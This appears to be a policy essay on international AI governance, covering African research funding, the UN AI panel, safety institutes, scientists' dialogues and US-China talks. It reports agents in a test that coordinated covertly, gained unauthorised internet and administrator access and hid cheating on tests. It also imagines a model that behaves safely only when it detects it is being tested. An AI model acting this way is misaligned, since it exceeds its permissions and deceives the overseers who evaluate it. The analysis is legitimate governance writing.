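Most of the hubs' funding comes from abroad. Thiga (2026), of Egerton University in Kenya, reports that most of the country's AI research funding comes from foreign grants. The Indaba's donors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and the Canadian and British governments. In *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*, Nigatu (2026) reports that participants in a workshop at the 2026 Indaba in Lagos discussed how to persuade African businesses to replace some of this money.

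Research subjects tend to match the funders' interests. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker concerned with global catastrophes, gave Abungu $294,000 for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the long-term future deserves great moral weight). Development agencies fund the Cape Town hub, where gender harms are a major subject. But this doesn't prove that donors changed anyone's mind, since researchers apply to funders who already like their ideas. Better evidence would be records of rejected proposals, or of groups that changed subject when they changed donors.

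The Global Center on AI Governance worked with Google, which sells cloud services, on a white paper about cloud policy. Matthew Smith, who co-wrote the African safety agenda, works at the International Development Research Centre, the Canadian agency that helps fund the Center's main projects. These ties deserve scrutiny, though they don't make the conclusions wrong.

British funding suggests that donors do not always impose their own definition of safety on the hubs they fund. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias, but British aid supports a hub in Cape Town that defines safety much more broadly.

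Nigatu worries that standards for good research exert a less visible kind of influence. The African AI Atlas project found 7.5 times as much African data by searching beyond the usual online repositories. Researchers who follow Western norms would have missed or rejected much of it. She also thinks that merely adding African languages to a large dataset is "borderline theatrical" if the people who speak them don't benefit or have a say in decisions.

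A project that depends on a few donors can also end suddenly. The Indaba is partly protected because no donor provides as much as 15% of its budget and several have given for more than four years. The Cape Town hub relies on two governments, and one of them, Britain, is cutting its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

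## Panels, networks and dialogues that bring researchers together

Vukosi Marivate can reach governments through the UN Panel. Other researchers reach them through the network of AI safety institutes, through private meetings of senior scientists, or by advising officials who negotiate with a rival power. These forums choose their participants in different ways, which affects what each can do.

| Forum | Who chooses the participants | What it produces |
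|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | The UN secretary-general proposes a list and the General Assembly votes on it | Annual reports and short briefs |
| Institutes' network | Member governments | Joint tests and advice on testing |
| Scientists' dialogues | The organisers | Statements and lists of research priorities |
| US-China talks | The two governments | Understandings between officials and leaders |

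### How the UN chose its panel

The General Assembly created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance with a single resolution in August 2025. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed them, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. António Guterres then recommended a list.

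The United States asked for a vote on the list, which the Assembly might otherwise have approved without one. The US delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the list. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

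Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and managed a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not reject one person without voting against the other 39.

The founding resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality. The table compares that limit with the seats the largest countries would have under other rules. The research column uses each country's share of 2024 AI papers, counting only those whose country Stanford HAI could identify.

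| Seats out of 40 | One voice per state | By population | By AI papers | Most the rules allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.2 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| India | 0.2 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| United States | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The limit disadvantages China and India the most and makes a panel proportional to population almost impossible. Such a panel would give Asia and the Pacific, with nearly 60% of the world's people, about 23 seats, but China and India could fill only four of them. If each state counted equally, the region would have 11 seats, as would Africa, while Western Europe and its partners would have six. The panel's rules are therefore closer to equal representation by state than by population.

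The resolution also allows no more than two members with the same affiliation, but does not limit how many can work in the same country. A Nigerian professor in Canada counts as Nigerian, although she may know less about the computing shortage in Lagos than a Canadian who teaches there.

### What the panel has produced

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the UN's AI panel with its climate and biodiversity equivalents. The climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each assessment, and the biodiversity panel takes about three. The AI panel has to report every year and can publish short briefs in between. It first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days later.

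The AI panel can work this fast partly because governments are less involved. Governments help choose the questions that the climate panel studies, review its drafts and approve its summaries. Developing countries wanted governments to have a weaker version of this role in the AI panel, but rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. This independence probably also makes the panel more candid, but it makes reports easier to ignore, because a government that has approved a summary has trouble disowning it later.

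The preliminary report summarises existing research in seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with what AI can do. The panel also describes a dilemma for officials, because by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

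The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* contains little that would be new to a specialist. It is more useful to a ministry with no AI researchers, which gets a free summary from people whose job isn't to sell it anything. But the panel published the full text only in English and French, and the executive summary in the UN's six official languages, according to the report. A Japanese or Kenyan official therefore has to read it in a second language.

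The panel's first brief, on 21 September, was more specific. It covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports its main findings:

- About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
- They coordinated through an internal software tool that nobody had designed for that purpose.
- They got onto the internet and obtained administrator access without permission.
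- They hid their attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tests.

The panel concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control such agents, especially as the agents get better at hiding what they do.

A panel with members from every UN region devoted its first brief to loss of control, even though China had urged it to treat capacity building as a core issue. This is evidence that wider representation need not dilute attention to severe risks. However, Bengio, who has worried about loss of control for years, probably influenced the choice, and the attack was also hard to ignore.

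Panel members do not all talk about risk in the same way. On the day of the brief, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her employer has a commercial reason to prefer calmer language. But Bengio also called for a rational discussion that separates what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

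### Conflicts of interest

Governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but Oweke points out that four of its 40 members have their main job at one.

The panel faced a different complaint on 25 September. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That phrase could cover anything from a personal payment to a grant for a member's university, which would differ greatly in seriousness.

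It is also unclear which way such ties would push the panel. Some early backers of both companies have given a lot of money to research on catastrophic risk, so a member who wanted to please them might exaggerate the danger as easily as play it down. The brief on Hugging Face, which came out four days before the article, was critical of OpenAI.

Excluding everyone with a connection to AI companies or their backers would leave few people who understand frontier models, so requiring members to disclose those connections is more realistic. In February, Britain asked the AI panel's members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The climate panel's member governments set its conflict-of-interest rules, but Oweke notes that the resolution on the AI panel did not set out how to draw up its rules. He attributes this to political expediency,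 as governments could not agree on more detail.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the panel published its report, with El Salvador and Estonia as chairs. Its founding resolution calls for the chairs to summarise the discussion rather than for governments to negotiate a text, so the meeting created no new obligations.

The two-day meeting's clearest achievement is that more than 170 countries attended, including most of the 118 that had joined none of the earlier initiatives. But if one delegate from each country had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken more than 14 hours, nearly all of the time available. Delegates at a meeting of this kind can learn which concerns many governments share, but they don't have time to settle a technical question.

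Two campaign coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, used the meeting to ask for a different agenda. They complained that American and Chinese companies dominate AI while poorer countries supply labour, minerals and energy for little return. According to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*, they asked for fairer data rules, accountability along supply chains and public investment in computing power. None of their main requests was about loss of control or weapons.

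The coalitions also wanted governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which every country has duties but those that contributed most to the problem do more. They had inequality in mind, but the principle also suits severe risks. It would put most of the cost of testing on the countries with frontier developers, and nearly all of an agreement's coverage depends on those countries.

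The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, when the panel will present its first full annual report. Until then, it is hard to say whether the Geneva meeting changed anything.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The institutes' network aims to work out how to measure what AI models can do, a much narrower purpose than that of the UN bodies. Its new name, which replaces "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science", describes this purpose fairly well. The network does not set limits on models or certify them as safe.

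The network's membership grew out of a statement that ten countries and the EU signed in Seoul in 2024. Germany and Italy signed and now take part through the EU, while Kenya joined without having signed. The members first met in San Francisco that November. Most are American allies or partners, so membership reflects friendly relations between governments more than how advanced each country's AI is.

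China's absence does little to hinder testing of Chinese models, because the leading ones have open weights. The British and American institutes could test Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot. But China has no part in choosing the tests, and its developers have little reason to trust results that American officials also use as an argument in a technology race. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called Chinese models "dangerous" while explaining why American laboratories had to stay ahead.

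Chinese testers have less access to American models than American testers have to Chinese ones. The best American models are closed, so Chinese testers can test only what the companies sell, and the companies may refuse to sell to them. Neither side can examine the other's unreleased models.

China is unlikely to gain full membership soon, given the mistrust. As a smaller step, a Chinese laboratory and a member institute could run the same published test on the same open-weight model. Comparing their scores would show whether their methods agree, without revealing any secrets. It would also help if China named one body to do this work.

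The network's other weakness is speed. The paper on the multilingual tests came out about a year after the institutes had run them. By then, developers had released much stronger models. Yearly joint exercises are good for improving methods, but the institutes can't use them to warn people about a newly released model.

### Scientists' dialogues

Senior scientists from China and the West have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023. The conveners of the first meeting included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Participants attend by invitation, speak for themselves, and issue a joint statement at the end of each meeting.

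| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare for AI emergencies together, require developers to show that their models are safe, and fund independent research on verification |
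| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give safety assurances before deployment, and countries should agree on red lines that others can verify |

The statements became more practical over time. Verification requires cooperation between countries, unlike a spending target. Chinese scientists signed a text on loss of control in Beijing before China's official safety framework covered the subject in any depth.

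The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came from a meeting held alongside the ICLR conference in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions. They divided safety research into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems after deployment. They also looked for research that competitors would benefit from sharing, as carmakers do with crash research.

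Scientists can agree on what to study more easily than on what to forbid, since no one has to give anything up to agree on a list of research topics. That makes the Singapore document less impressive as diplomacy but possibly more useful to a doctoral student in Lagos or Tokyo who is choosing a subject. A good test of its influence would be whether funders in several countries start allocating money according to its list.

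### Whether the statements changed policy

The evidence that the scientists' statements changed policy is mostly that the policy changes came afterwards. Two months after scientists at the Beijing meeting proposed red lines, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used the term "red lines" in its framework the following year. In 2024, scientists at the Venice meeting asked for joint preparation for emergencies, and two years later the United States and China agreed on an incident channel.

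These matches are suggestive, but all of them have other good explanations. British and Korean officials had been preparing the Seoul commitments for months. The incident channel was probably a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which Bessent discussed at length when he announced the channel. The Oxford spending target is the easiest request to trace because it includes a number, and no government has made it a rule.

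Organisers of these dialogues often compare them with the Pugwash conferences. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons, and they and their successors kept meeting throughout the Cold War. The organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

Pugwash made its best-known technical contribution when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to detect secret underground nuclear tests, because Soviet leaders regarded foreign inspectors as spies. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, unmanned seismic stations in both countries. Nikita Khrushchev accepted the idea in a letter to John F. Kennedy that December and offered a few sites.

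The United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree on the number of inspections, so the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground. The treaty came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. Pugwash probably gave them a better idea of what was technically possible once they wanted a deal.

That is a reasonable hope for the AI dialogues too, but their scientists have less influence over the technology and a harder verification problem. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, and many of the Pugwash scientists had helped build them or advised national leaders. Private companies own most frontier models, and a professor who signs a statement in Venice can't speak for OpenAI or DeepSeek. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a dangerous training run looks much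 like a harmless one from outside. The AI dialogues therefore need inventions like the sealed stations even more than Pugwash did, and verification research is a better use of the scientists' time than another statement of principles.

The dialogues are also less international than their name suggests, since Zeng's index records nobody from India, Japan or South Africa at the first three. This selection makes sense if the aim is to reduce mistrust between the countries with frontier developers, but it makes the dialogues a poor source of information about how models fail in other countries.

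### Official talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in May 2024, in Geneva. The Americans complained about China's "misuse" of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, according to *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

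The talks resumed under Donald Trump as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent wanted both sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism.

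Trump and Xi confirmed the plan during Xi's state visit to the United States a few days later. The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described the same arrangements but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

Neither account defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved an American company's agents and an American website, so Washington might have treated it as a domestic matter. But agents that can escape a test and reach an outside server can also reach a Chinese one, and China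 would want to know before it mistook them for an American cyberattack.

玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk. It also proposed that the November talks settle which incidents each side must report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if a government stays silent. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes also discussing what developers must do before they release a system. This would reduce risk earlier, but it would require both governments to restrain their own companies, which a telephone line doesn't.

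Putting AI inside the trade talks has advantages, since the two sides have held eight rounds and the negotiators know each other. But AI safety could become a bargaining chip, or discussions of it could stop when the next quarrel over tariffs begins. Ministries of finance and commerce also employ few people who can judge whether a model has escaped control.

### The November meetings

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. His wording, quoted in full in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, leaves some doubt about what they had agreed. He first said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a person. The first version would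 cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

No written statement from the meeting includes the understanding, according to VOA. China's account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems.

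Human involvement could also mean very little in practice. If software proposed 1,000 targets in a day, a commander could approve the whole operation with one signature, and a person would still have been involved. Checking each target for two minutes would take about 33 hours, so the army would need several officers or fewer strikes. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither the US nor China has explained what kind of involvement it means or how anyone would monitor it.

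The understanding is broader than the one Biden reached with Xi on nuclear weapons but much less firm. In 2024 both governments included the nuclear commitment in their written accounts of the meeting. In 2026 the only evidence for the broader understanding is an American minister's description of it.

The planned November session of the AI dialogue may not have taken place. Before the APEC summit, Bessent said he would use the Shenzhen meetings to discuss a channel for warnings and an exchange of practices for testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Those talks seem to have been separate from the planned session, because on 21 November, two days after the leaders had met, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had formally confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November. A caption in Abiri's article of 24 November also referred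 to the dialogue as upcoming.

As of 5 December, neither government seems to have announced that the session took place or explained why it did not. China's silence is probably informative, because it publicises smaller meetings. According to the Egyptian site elbalad.news, its commerce ministry announced in November that a US-China working group on farm trade had met in Beijing, and that the trade board above it had met by video on 13 November. The AI session may have slipped by a few weeks, or the officials may have met privately. Either way, there is still no public definition of an incident.

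### A two-track summit

The AI summits bring together a wider group than the US-China talks, but each host has largely been free to change the summits' subject. In early 2025, before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) proposed a more permanent structure for them. Its 30 authors, who did not all agree with every recommendation, include Bengio, Sumaya Nur Adan and several Chinese scholars such as Zeng Yi and Xue Lan.

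The proposal would split each summit into two tracks, unrelated to Track 1 and Track 2 diplomacy. A core track would cover the governance of the most advanced AI. Countries would qualify for it through their AI capabilities, legal power over leading developers, expertise or regulation, and the main companies would also take part. An open track would include a wider group of countries and cover uses of AI in the public interest, with the host choosing the agenda.

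Several other changes would make the series less dependent on each host:

- Core members would choose hosts two years ahead by voting on bids, and would rotate between regions where possible.
- The previous, current and next hosts would plan together.
- A small permanent staff would remain from one summit to the next.
- Officials and technical experts would meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises.

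The last of these addresses the complaint by Hickok and colleagues that nobody tracks whether governments keep their commitments. The core track would also have kept severe risks from being left out, as they were from the main declaration in New Delhi. Velasco and colleagues argue that a narrow subject helps agreements succeed, citing the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals.

This would exclude most developing countries from the most consequential discussion. Kenya would probably fail the capability test, although it belongs to the institutes' network and has helped run joint evaluations. Only core members could host or set the main agenda. The open track could then become the kind of sideline Okolo and Raji object to, where many countries are represented but have little influence.

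Letting countries also qualify for the core track by contributing test results would be a modest change that reduces this problem. It would let Kenya in now and give India a reason to finish its institute. The group would stay small because few governments run such tests. Regional bodies such as the African Union could hold a seat on behalf of countries that don't qualify.

It is harder to say whether the United States would join. Trump told the APEC summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. But he has been willing to make deals directly with Xi, so a core track might have to begin with whatever their two governments have already agreed.

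### Matching the forum to the task

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou discovers that its latest open-weight model behaves safely only when it detects that it is being tested, and thousands of people have already downloaded it. China would need to warn the United States within hours, and only an official channel could carry the warning that quickly. A UN body with 193 members would be too slow and might leak the information.

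Testers would then have to check whether the report was true. The institutes in London, Tokyo and Singapore could download the model and repeat the experiment within days, and Kenya's could check whether the model also behaved differently in Kiswahili. Over the following months, the UN Panel could write a brief explaining how serious the risk was to every government, including those with no experts to consult. Meanwhile, scientists from both sides could discuss how to detect similar models in future, with less risk of embarrassing their governments.

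The governments that can enforce requirements on companies, mainly those of the US and China, should decide what companies must do before releasing a product. Panels, networks and dialogues can supply evidence and suggest wording, but none of them can make OpenAI or Alibaba delay a product.

The most serious gap in this sequence is between the warning and the test. The officials on both sides of the US-China channel are likely to be trade negotiators, while the people who could check an alarming report belong to a network that excludes China. Adding a few technical staff from each country to the channel would cost very little, and they could start by agreeing on a test whose results both sides would trust.
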